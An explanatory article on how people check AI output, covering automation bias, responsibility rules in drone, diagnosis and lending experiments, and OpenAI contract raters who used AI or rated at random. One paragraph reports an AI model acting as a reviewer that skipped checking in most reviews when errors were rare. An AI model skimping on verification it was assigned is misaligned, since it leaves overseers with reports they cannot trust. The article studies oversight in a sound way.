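After the task, the students rated their agreement with the statement "I felt responsible for the task" on a seven-point scale. Both groups agreed with the statement, and they did not differ significantly in their ratings of responsibility, how much effort they had put in, or how well they had done. This is one of the few experiments on checking a machine's work that measured felt responsibility, and its results do not support the idea that the students missed defects because they had handed responsibility to the robot.

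It doesn't rule the idea out either. With so few students, a modest difference could have gone undetected. The students also answered the question after finishing the work, and someone can feel responsible for "the task" in general without feeling responsible for one overlooked scratch.

The study's design allows for another explanation, unrelated to teams. Students working alone came across 72 unmarked defects in the first three blocks, while those following the robot came across none. By the last block, the students following the robot had searched 240 images with nothing new to find, so they had less practice at spotting a defect unaided and less reason to expect one. People might become just as inattentive after inspecting 240 flawless boards without a robot.

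### How much a second check is worth

Over the whole experiment the robot's marks covered 94.8% of defects and missed 5.2%. Students working alone found 84% of the robot's five misses. If a second checker performs at that level, the share of all defects that gets past both checks is

$$5.2\% \times (1 - 0.84) \approx 0.8\%$$

Students who followed the robot found 66%, which gives

$$5.2\% \times (1 - 0.66) \approx 1.8\%$$

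Out of 10,000 defects, the robot alone would miss 520. Adding a human checker who works as carefully as if alone would cut that to about 83, while one who is less careful because the robot has already checked would cut it to about 177. The less careful checker still catches about two-thirds of the defects the robot missed, so the second check is well worth having. But more than twice as many defects escape as a manager would expect from testing the robot and the human separately.

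This calculation assumes that the defects a machine misses are no harder for people to see than other defects. That was roughly true in the experiment, because the researchers chose which five defects the machine would miss. Students working alone found about 80% of all defects and a similar share of those five. In real work the assumption is often false. A chatbot's most convincing false statement may get past an automatic checker and a tired rater for the same reason. When that happens, the second check catches less even if the rater is doing their best.

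Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists made mistakes because they treated an AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. If both readings rest on the same evidence, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### Raters who see a model's suggestions

Companies can save money by having a model label data first and asking raters to confirm or change its labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 410 raters to test how this affects the labels. In the main task, raters read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and decided which of 20 labels applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five raters read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least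 three of them chose it.

Raters working without help chose, by majority, only 40% of the labels that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had suggested for the same excerpts. The figure rose to between 81% and 87% when raters could see the suggestions, whether the screen listed them without a source, listed them as coming from AI, or highlighted them in advance.

The raters do not seem to have rushed. They averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though some of the extra time probably went on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. Schroeder and colleagues also included questions on which nearly all earlier raters had agreed, to check basic understanding. Raters failed 11.6% of these overall, and suggestions did not significantly change the failure rate.

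These results are hard to interpret as carelessness, because the task had no agreed right answers. The suggestions may have helped raters notice themes they would otherwise have overlooked, or led them to accept doubtful labels they could not quite rule out. Raters who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers, which fits either explanation. Schroeder and colleagues did not ask whether these raters felt less responsible.

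Whatever the raters' reasons, the suggestions undermined the purpose of having five raters. A majority vote can correct mistakes made by one or two raters, but five people who have read the same suggestion may all make the same mistake. Raters applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts without assistance and to 19 with GPT-4's suggestions shown as plain text. Someone using the assisted labels would get a different idea of why people got vaccinated.

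The suggestions also made the model look better than it was, because they influenced the labels it was scored against. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the human labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unassisted raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its suggestions.

### Teachers and the harsh grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used a task with a clear right answer. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a grade of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong. A list stated which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to see either four correct answers, which deserved an 8 and made the grade too harsh, or one, which deserved a 2 and made it too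 lenient. They also randomized whether the teacher read that a colleague or an algorithm had given the grade. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the exercise deserved.

The researchers measured how far the teacher's grade was from the correct one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by three points.

| | Grade attributed to a colleague | Grade attributed to an algorithm |
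|---|---|---|
| Harsh grade: average distance from the correct grade | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient grade: average distance from the correct grade | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less fully when they thought an algorithm had given it. Goulas and colleagues estimate that this left 22% more error, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The raw averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. For lenient grades, the supposed source made no significant difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Regardless of the supposed source, teachers who saw a lenient grade were further from the right answer on average than those who saw a harsh one.

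These figures measure the size of the remaining error, not how many teachers left the grade unchanged. The average could have risen because more teachers accepted the 5, or because the same number changed it but by smaller amounts.

Loafing is a poor explanation for the difference. Typing an 8 takes no more effort than typing a 5, and the list already contained most of the marking. Every teacher was reviewing an earlier grade, so the task was equally redundant in both groups. Only the source of that grade varied, which makes this a better test of deference than of effort.

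In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account of the research for general readers, Megalokonomou says of the algorithm, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for that interpretation is weaker than the evidence for the main result. After grading, teachers rated the original grader, human or algorithm, on qualities including ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues calculate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the algorithm's effect on harsh grades, and perceived responsibility for 47%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate shares of the effect. The article also states in one place that teachers thought the algorithm was more able than a colleague when the grade was harsh, and in another that they thought it was less able.

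The teachers rated how responsible the original grader was but did not rate their own responsibility for the final grade, so these ratings alone are not evidence of moral disengagement. A teacher who considers the algorithm accountable may be displacing responsibility onto it, or may think that an accountable grader is more likely to be right.

### Is it loafing or trust?

Relying on a source that has been right so far is often sensible. The people working with the robot had seen it make 72 correct marks and no misses before the researchers, without warning, made it miss 5 of 24 defects in the last block. Until then, searching every board carefully had gained them nothing, so it would be odd to call their reliance on the robot a moral lapse.

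*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which the reviewer was an AI model. Given an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it lost an expected 30 minutes, and the model checked every line in 54% of reviews. An AI's behaviour is not evidence of what people feel, but the experiment shows that checking can fall with the error rate simply because the reviewer has compared the time a check takes with the time that skipping it is likely to lose.

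Trust and loafing are hard to tell apart in an experiment that varies only the partner's reliability, because both predict less checking when the partner is good. A person may check less because they trust the partner and expect few misses, or because they loaf more readily when the partner is capable.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, came closer by varying effort and reliability separately. They asked 2,784 online raters to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from ten company reports. Half the raters could reject a figure with one click, and the rest also had to enter the right value. The first three figures were all correct for half the raters and all wrong for the others. Half could earn a 75-pence bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%.

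Raters rejected fewer figures when they had to enter the right value. They accepted more wrong figures, as would be expected if they were saving effort, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy did not fall. The bonus made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three bad figures in a row. This second result counts against the idea that raters quickly adjust their trust in a machine to its record, though three figures are far fewer than the 240 images that preceded the robot's first miss.

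The trust raters already had in AI mattered more. Some had completed a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, and those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors. This is a correlation, so it can't show that changing a rater's opinion of AI would change their work. It also doesn't explain the most common kind of failure. Raters caught 82% of figures with a misspelt or invented value but only 31% of those that were wrong under the rules for what counts as an emission. Many raters probably didn't understand the rules well enough, and trying harder would not have helped much.

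A warning can change how much people trust an AI without changing their task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports an experiment in which 93% of people who had been warned that an AI could err later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of people who hadn't been warned. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI erred did not differ significantly. Some of the warned participants may have been more willing to say they had noticed errors, so these self-reports are weaker evidence than a count of errors caught.

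People can also trust machines too little. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Professionals with their own knowledge of a case may discount machine output that an online rater would trust.

The clearest evidence for loafing remains Cymek's comparison of pairs with and without individual feedback. Checking recovered when people expected feedback. Trust alone doesn't easily explain this, because the prospect of feedback did not make the partner or the automation any less reliable. People may have checked more because they felt more responsible or didn't want to look bad.

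A fuller test would vary both the machine's reliability and whether researchers can trace a missed error to the person who missed it. It would also ask checkers, partway through, how many errors they expect to remain. Checkers who trust the machine should expect few, while those who are loafing may expect many and leave them for someone else. This test would not detect moral disengagement. Experiments that explicitly state who will answer for a mistake are better suited to that.

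Even before the matter is settled, a company that only wants more errors caught could plant known errors among a model's suggestions, as it already does with gold questions, and tell raters whether they found them. This would make errors less rare, give raters practice in spotting them and make individual effort visible, though the company couldn't tell which of the three had caused any improvement.

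## Experiments on who answers for an AI's mistake

An employer can tell people who check an AI's work that they alone will answer for mistakes, or that the AI's developers share the blame. It can also leave them so little to decide that they hardly feel involved. Experiments published in 2026 tested each of these conditions on people who oversaw drones or diagnosed patients, but nobody seems to have tested them on people who rate chatbot answers.

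### A drone with one permitted action

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm signalled a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera. When the video stopped, the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all.

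A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one of the actions. On the first nine flights, the right action was always available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience one. They then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

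People with one permitted action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six. They had also chosen faster and picked the right action more often on the first nine flights.

The only action this group could choose was always right, so a participant who clicked on it without watching the video would have had a perfect score. Participants felt less responsible but had good outcomes because the same restriction took away the decision and guaranteed the right answer. The accuracy figures are therefore almost no evidence of how much care anyone took, and they don't show that people do better work when they feel less responsible.

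The lower sense of responsibility is not evidence of moral disengagement either, because Bandura's theory is about people who deny responsibility they really have. No action could have saved the drone on the tenth flight in either group. People with one option were less inclined to think that they had caused the crash or could have prevented it, and they were right. People with several options presumably thought, mistakenly, that another choice might have worked.

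If participants had displaced their responsibility onto the AI, they should have held it more responsible when it left them only one action. The evidence is unclear. Faas and colleagues summarise the ratings of the AI and its developer as unchanged across the groups, but their detailed results include a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups in ratings of the AI, though not of the developer.

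Cutting the options from six to two did not significantly change participants' sense of responsibility or their accuracy. The AI removed the least suitable actions first, and participants would probably have avoided most of them anyway. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against pseudo-choices, which exist only so that a human can be said to have decided.

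A content reviewer whose screen offers only a "confirm" button is in much the same position as the one-action group. Participants in that group could also reject the action, but did so in only about 3% of decisions, and rejecting it would not have helped the drone. The experiment included no flights where the AI's single recommendation was wrong and an attentive person could have done better. Companies employ reviewers for those cases, which are also where a weaker sense of responsibility might do harm.

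### Ninety-six physicians and a chatbot

For *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu recruited licensed hospital physicians through a Chinese online platform between December 2025 and January 2026. They analysed the results of 96 who passed attention checks. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing examination.

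For each case, a physician entered a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from ChatGPT. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician went on to the next case. If they differed, the physician could revise the original diagnosis before submitting it.

Liu and Wu randomly assigned the physicians to four groups of 24, which differed only in what they read about responsibility.

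| Group | Rule on responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None stated | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | The physician bears all of it | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | A cue about responsibility appears when the physician and the chatbot disagree | 71.7% | 0.040 |

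"Dynamic" means that the cue appeared only when the physician and the chatbot disagreed. For example, if a physician diagnosed indigestion and the chatbot suggested a heart attack, the physician would see the cue while deciding whether to change the diagnosis. If both had said indigestion, the physician would move on to the next case without seeing the cue.

The full and equal groups read a statement before they began and saw a matching prompt before finalising a diagnosis, so the dynamic group's advantage may come partly from the wording of its cue, not only its timing.

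The dynamic group got an average of 1.25 more cases right out of ten than the control group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P=.004). The equal group got about one fewer right than the control group, but this could be chance (P=.07). The full responsibility group did practically the same as the control group.

The statement assigning full responsibility may have had no detectable effect because physicians already expect to answer for their diagnoses. Liu and Wu take the null result as a sign that pressure from liability isn't enough to overcome the biases that come with using an AI. But the patients were invented and nobody could sue the participants, so the experiment tested only the effect of a statement about liability.

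All four groups of physicians were about equally accurate before they saw the chatbot's advice, so reading about their responsibility had not made them noticeably better at working out the case. The differences between the groups arose from how they used the advice.

Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the chatbot and revised their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups. The equal and dynamic groups did not differ significantly in how often they did so, but their final accuracy differed by 22 percentage points. If they did revise about equally often, the dynamic group must have been better at judging which diagnoses to change.

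A lending experiment is consistent with this. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan evaluators improved on an algorithm's decisions when they overrode it mainly where they noticed it contradicting itself. Disagreeing with it too much made decisions worse.

### Did sharing responsibility make the physicians careless?

Liu and Wu suggest that the equal group's results may reflect diffusion of responsibility or social loafing. They did not ask physicians how responsible they felt, and they acknowledge that the explanation is untested.

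The closest measure of felt responsibility was how much credit physicians gave themselves. Both the equal and dynamic groups claimed less credit than the others and found the task less demanding. If claiming less credit meant feeling less responsible, and feeling less responsible meant taking less care, the dynamic group should have done badly too, but it had the best results of all. Credit for success is different from responsibility for failure, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that accuracy simply rises and falls with a sense of ownership.

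The confidence results fit the idea of diffusion somewhat better, but the figures are puzzling. Liu and Wu say they took the difference between a physician's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correctness of the diagnosis, scored as 0 or 1. One group had an average difference of 0.040 even though it got 28% of its diagnoses wrong. That is hardly possible on their definition, because the physicians would have needed almost complete confidence whenever they were right and almost none whenever they were wrong.

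The numbers make more sense if they are the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. In that case, the equal group averaged about 0.88 in confidence and was right half the time, while the dynamic group averaged about 0.76 and was right 72% of the time. Physicians who shared responsibility with the developers would then have been the most confident and the least accurate. They may have stopped checking, or they may have taken the chatbot's agreement as proof.

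Each group had only 24 physicians, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. The dynamic rule's benefit over the control group could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 21 percentage points. Liu and Wu also compared every group with every other, which makes a chance finding more likely. The dynamic group's advantage would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for six comparisons, but the difference between full and equal responsibility (P=.047) would not.

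The study used only ten simulated cases. Liu and Wu mention alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings that appear too often. A cue that works on a physician's sixth case may have little effect on a content reviewer who has already seen it two hundred times that day.

### Sharing blame with an AI or with a colleague

People may be less willing to blame an AI than Bandura's theory suggests. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,801 participants. Each participant read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank and made a mistake. The team was either two people or one person and an AI system. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault.

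Participants then divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. Higher numbers meant more responsibility for the human member, or for the first member if both were human. In some versions participants imagined themselves as that member, and in others they judged somebody else.

| Person judged | Mistake | Share when the teammate was human | Share when the teammate was an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
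| The participant | Discriminatory lending (first study) | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| The participant | Irresponsible lending | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| The participant | Discriminatory lending (fourth study) | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Somebody else | Discriminatory lending | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Somebody else | Falsified financial information | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Somebody else | Wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 |

Participants put more responsibility on the human when the teammate was an AI, even when that meant blaming themselves. They did so for both a filing error and falsified records. They still judged themselves less harshly than they judged others.

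Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose than a human colleague, and this perception accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it. Participants rated autonomy and responsibility in the same sitting, so they may have decided whom to blame and then described that person as freer. Feeling threatened by the AI did not explain the result, nor did believing it lacked a mind.

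These studies compare people who had an AI teammate with people who had a human one, but include nobody who worked alone. A person working alone would presumably accept nearly all of the responsibility, while participants with an AI teammate accepted only about half. Having an AI teammate can therefore reduce the responsibility people accept, though by less than having a human teammate would.

The scale also forced a trade-off, because every point taken from the AI went to the human. A participant who thought blaming software made no sense had to move the slider towards the person, even if they felt no duty themselves. The participants were imagining jobs they did not have, and nobody measured whether those who accepted more responsibility would have checked the loans more carefully.

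*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a research summary from MIT, describes experiments in which participants read about biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. They considered the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, by about as much as when a human adviser had. This differs from Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that an AI absorbs less blame than a human. The roles may explain the difference, since an adviser, human or AI, leaves the final decision to someone else, whereas a human teammate is usually a full participant.

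### A virtual partner called Bobby

Both sets of studies asked people to assign blame in a story. By contrast, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, had people do a task and asked after each attempt how much control they felt over the outcome.

A circle grew on the screen, and participants had to stop it before it turned red. They lost points every time, but fewer if they waited longer, and the most if nobody stopped the circle. They worked sometimes alone and sometimes with a partner called Bobby, a simple program shown as a smiling face. Bobby stopped the circle on 30% of attempts, and only when it was already large. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers described Bobby as clearly artificial but liable to feel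 "sad" if nobody acted.

In the first experiment, with 123 people analyzed, participants rated their control at 69 out of 100 when working alone and 63 when working with Bobby. In the second, with 102 people, the ratings were 72 and 62. These averages cover only the attempts on which participants stopped the circle themselves. Their action and its result were the same in both cases, but they felt less in control when working with Bobby because somebody else could have stepped in.

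In one version of the second experiment, the artificial partner, Bobby, watched but could not act, and participants did not report significantly less control. In an earlier thesis from the same university, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, people reported less control with a partner whether the experimenters described it as a human, a robot or a preprogrammed computer. The effect seems to come from sharing a task and isn't specific to AI.

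Le and colleagues also used an implicit measure of agency, which does not rely on people describing their feelings. When people cause something deliberately, the delay between their action and its effect tends to seem shorter than an equal delay between two events they only watch. Psychologists call this temporal binding. A tone sounded and the circle changed colour up to 1.25 seconds after a participant stopped it. The participant then held down the space bar for as long as the delay had seemed to last.

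Participants in the first experiment reproduced 98% of the true delay when alone and 91% with Bobby. In the second, they reproduced 89% when alone and 84% with Bobby. By this measure, their sense of having caused the outcome was slightly stronger with a partner, although they said they had less control. Le and colleagues suggest that people unconsciously keep closer track of their own actions when someone else might act too.

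The differences are small, and psychologists disagree about what temporal binding measures. It can occur between causally linked events that nobody intended, so it may reflect perceiving a cause more than feeling like an agent. The time estimates also did not differ reliably between the partner who acted and the one who only watched, so they support the claim that Bobby had to be able to act less strongly than the control ratings do.

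The simpler result is more useful for raters. Someone who knows that a filter or a colleague could catch the same error may feel less in control of whether it gets through. This doesn't show that they would look less carefully. Participants stopped the circle less often with Bobby, on about two-thirds of attempts instead of four-fifths, but Bobby had sometimes stopped it first. They also rated their control, not their responsibility, although coverage of the experiments describes them as feeling less responsible. A rater who has little control over a chatbot's behaviour can still feel obliged to do the job properly.

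### When being accountable helps

Long before chatbots, psychologists asked whether people would watch automated systems more closely if they had to answer for their own performance. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes two kinds of error they wanted to reduce. People make omission errors when they miss something because an automated aid didn't point it out. They make commission errors when they follow an aid's instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

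Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid missed six events out of 100. Students who had it overlooked an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it overlooked 0.2. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it on an average of 3.9 of them, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always correct and that the aid was not. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 89 against 84.

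The evidence that accountability reduces such errors is mixed. The abstract of *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a benefit for participants who saw themselves as accountable. In *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues), professional pilots flew simulated flights, and making some of them accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable performed better, whatever the researchers had told them.

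This resembles the null result for physicians with full responsibility. Pilots, too, already have a strong idea of what they answer for, and an experimenter's reminder may not add to it. The pilots who felt accountable may also have been more careful to begin with. The researchers noticed the difference only when they went back over the data, so it can't show that making the other pilots feel accountable would have improved their performance.

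Students seem easier to influence than pilots. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but holding participants accountable eliminated the difference. Raters probably fall between students and pilots. Some are doctors or lawyers who bring professional standards, while others do the work for a few weeks and have never been told who uses their work.

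The results also depend on when people learn that they will have to explain themselves, and to whom. Tetlock, in *Accountability*, assumes that people generally want the approval of those they answer to. If they know what that audience thinks, they can agree with it. If they don't know, and learn before seeing the evidence that they will have to justify themselves, they often look for weaknesses in their own reasoning in advance, as Tetlock found in later work. People who have already committed themselves have an incentive to defend what they said.

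Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, review a large body of research on when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends field trials before anyone relies on it to improve the work of intelligence agencies.

In *Do the Right Thing*, account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could push them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

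Raters might behave the same way. If they know that the contractor compares their scores with the majority, or that the client likes cheerful answers, being accountable gives them a reason to predict those preferences, and they may work hard at it. A rater who suspects that a popular answer about ibuprofen is dangerous would then take a risk by marking it down.

### Responsibility that could make raters more careful

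The most promising approach in these experiments is to make people answer for a particular decision while they can still change it. The dynamic cue did this, and it is the only rule on responsibility here that clearly improved professionals' work. A general statement that the physician was responsible had no measurable effect. The same could be true of a code of conduct that raters sign on their first day, or of a legal duty to oversee an AI if that duty never affects what the overseer sees on the screen.

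If a company copied the dynamic rule by asking raters for a reason only when they disagree with a model's suggestion, they could finish faster by agreeing. The physicians had less opportunity to take this shortcut because they had to enter their own diagnosis before they saw the chatbot's. A company could likewise have raters score an answer before they see the model's score, and ask for an explanation where the two differ. It would also have to check some cases where the scores agree, since a rater who makes the same mistake as the model wouldn't be asked to explain it.

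Asking for reasons is a form of process accountability, which judges people by how they reach a decision. Gold questions are a form of outcome accountability, which judges people by whether the decision was right. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of judging the process, but also points out blind spots in that research. In practice, a rater can write a plausible reason for a choice made in two seconds. Gold questions can expose such hasty choices but also have gaps, so a company would do well to use them and ask for reasons too.

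The person must also be able to act on what they find. Holding a reviewer answerable for a decision the software has already made blames them without giving them any chance to prevent harm. A reviewer in that position who says "it isn't up to me" may be describing the job accurately. Calling the remark moral disengagement would require showing that the reviewer had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise.

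None of these experiments shows that people take less care because they feel less responsible. Adding a question about felt responsibility before each final diagnosis in Liu and Wu's design would do much to test this.

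## OpenAI's contract raters and the use of AI to do their ratings

Contractors who rate answers for OpenAI are not allowed to use AI, unlike the physicians in Liu and Wu's study, who could read a chatbot's diagnosis before making their own. In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that some of these contractors had lost their jobs for using it. Another rater told the site about choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst, and doubted that this mattered much because hundreds of other people were rating too.

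That remark is close to a textbook case of diffusion of responsibility. 404 Media relied on leaked documents and at most five anonymous contractors, so its reports can show that these things happen, but not how often.

### What Project Lily's raters know about users

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt and summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. The project's aims include making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from presenting itself as human.

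The dashboard shows no usernames, and OpenAI first runs the conversations through a model that removes personal information. The company acknowledges that this model makes mistakes. Some tasks also include a summary of the user's earlier requests to the chatbot, which can include where the person may live. Some users ask ChatGPT not to share what they write. Raters have to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise safety concerns, but OpenAI has a separate operation for reviewing users who may be violent.

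These raters are in one sense much closer to users than the workers who clicked on cells for Chandler and Kapelner, because they may know a stranger's worries in some detail. But their ratings probably don't affect that stranger, who has presumably already had a reply. Any benefit or harm goes to people who use a later version of the chatbot.

Closeness of this kind can still affect a rater. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account of similar work, describes users' prompts as "quirky and sad and heartbreaking". The writer scored each reply from 1 to 5, justified the score in writing, and wondered whether users knew that they had agreed to share their "private agonies". This rater clearly still saw users as people, though that may not have made the scores any better.

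### The ban on AI and the dismissals

Eight days after the first article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported on several OpenAI projects, which can include more than ten thousand contractors. Contractors may not use AI for their work. Some contractors check others' work, and part of their job is to catch people who break this rule.

The checkers can't use AI either, including Grammarly and AI translation. Their instructions also rule out AI-detection software as unreliable. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell a rater what made them suspicious, because that would teach people what to hide.

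This secrecy makes sense, but it leaves an honest rater with a tidy style unable to answer an accusation of using AI. Contractors post examples in Slack channels and ask colleagues, "Is this AI?" One contractor said the answer is usually yes, but people post only what already looks suspicious, and the colleagues who answer are guessing too.

Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about these projects said companies had dismissed people for using AI. One said it happens "all the time" and that "tons" have been caught among thousands. Another admitted to using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

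Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to produce and review AI training data. Mercor said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals.

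The rater who chose at random was a fourth person, who had worked for "various AI companies". Cox doesn't say whether this person worked on Project Lily. They said they either "pay zero attention to the results" or purposely choose the worst one. They felt they were "getting paid to make AI worse", though they weren't sure how much difference it made with hundreds of others rating.

Moral disengagement explains only some of this. The rater said, "I did feel guilty about doing this kind of work at the start", which suggests guilt about training AI at all, rather than about doing it badly. Someone who sabotages the work because they think it is wrong is acting on a moral standard. For that person, the hundreds of other raters are more an obstacle than an excuse. The random clicking fits Bandura's theory better, but people also click at random when they are bored or want to finish.

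### How much one rater can change

Hundreds of other raters make one vote unimportant only if they rate the same item, but they are usually spread over thousands of items.

Suppose that an odd number of raters vote on which of two answers is better, and that each is independently right 80% of the time. One person's vote decides the result only when everyone else splits evenly. With three raters, the other two split with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. With $n$ raters, the probability is

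$$\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2} \times 0.8^{(n-1)/2} \times 0.2^{(n-1)/2}$$

The table also shows how often the majority is right if one rater stops trying, or deliberately picks whichever answer they think is worse.

| Raters per item | Chance that one vote decides | Majority right, all careful | One chooses at random | One picks the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
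| 5 | 0.15 | 94% | 90% | 85% |
| 11 | 0.03 | 99% | 98% | 97% |

The excuse that one careless rater makes little difference is almost true when the majority of eleven raters decides. But if there are only three raters and one chooses at random, the majority is right no more often than a single careful rater would be.

Published datasets tend to have few raters per item. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used one in which five workers labelled each social media comment for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. In another, two ordinary raters and two experts judged each pair of chatbot answers. Nobody outside Project Lily seems to have reported how many people rate each of its tasks. Because every task requires a summary and a critique, having eleven people do each one would be expensive.

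In the dataset of chatbot answers, each rater judged about 180 items on average. A rater who chose at random on 180 items, with two careful colleagues also rating each one, would add about 17 wrong results. With four careful colleagues, the number would be about 8.

Instead of taking a majority vote, companies can train the reward model on every individual comparison, so that every vote affects it. If 800 of 1,000 similar comparisons favour answer A and one rater changes one of those votes to B, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks by about 0.006. The effect is tiny but certain, and it grows with every careless click.

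### What happens when one rater in five does it

In the earlier ibuprofen example, 80% of careful raters preferred the accurate answer A to the falsely reassuring answer B, and A's share fell to 74% when a fifth of all raters chose at random. If that fifth instead reverse their honest choices, 80% of them will pick B and 20% will pick A, so A's share will be $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$.

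Raters who copy a chatbot have a different effect, because they all tend to give the same answer. The table assumes that they use the same chatbot and that it always picks the same one of the two replies. The log-odds are the gap between the two replies' scores that a reward model would learn.

| What one rater in five does | Share choosing A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses carefully, like everyone else | 80% | 1.39 |
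| Chooses at random | 74% | 1.05 |
| Picks the answer they think is worse | 68% | 0.75 |
| Copies a chatbot that prefers B | 64% | 0.58 |
| Copies a chatbot that prefers A | 84% | 1.66 |

Raters who copy a chatbot's wrong choice do more damage here than raters who sabotage their ratings. Saboteurs still disagree with one another, because those who honestly prefer B choose A. Copying a chatbot's right choice helps, although it leads the company to believe that people agree more than they do. For Project Lily, the likely problem is sycophancy. A chatbot that flatters users may also give high scores to flattering answers, which is a fault that human raters are there to correct.

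Random clicking also blurs the difference between slight preferences and strong ones, because the reward model loses the most information where careful raters agree most. Suppose that 99% of careful raters reject an obviously dangerous answer, which gives log-odds of 4.60. If a fifth of all raters choose at random, the share falls to 89% and the log-odds fall by more than half, to 2.11. Where careful raters split 60 to 40, the log-odds fall by only about a fifth.

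### How many crowdworkers use AI

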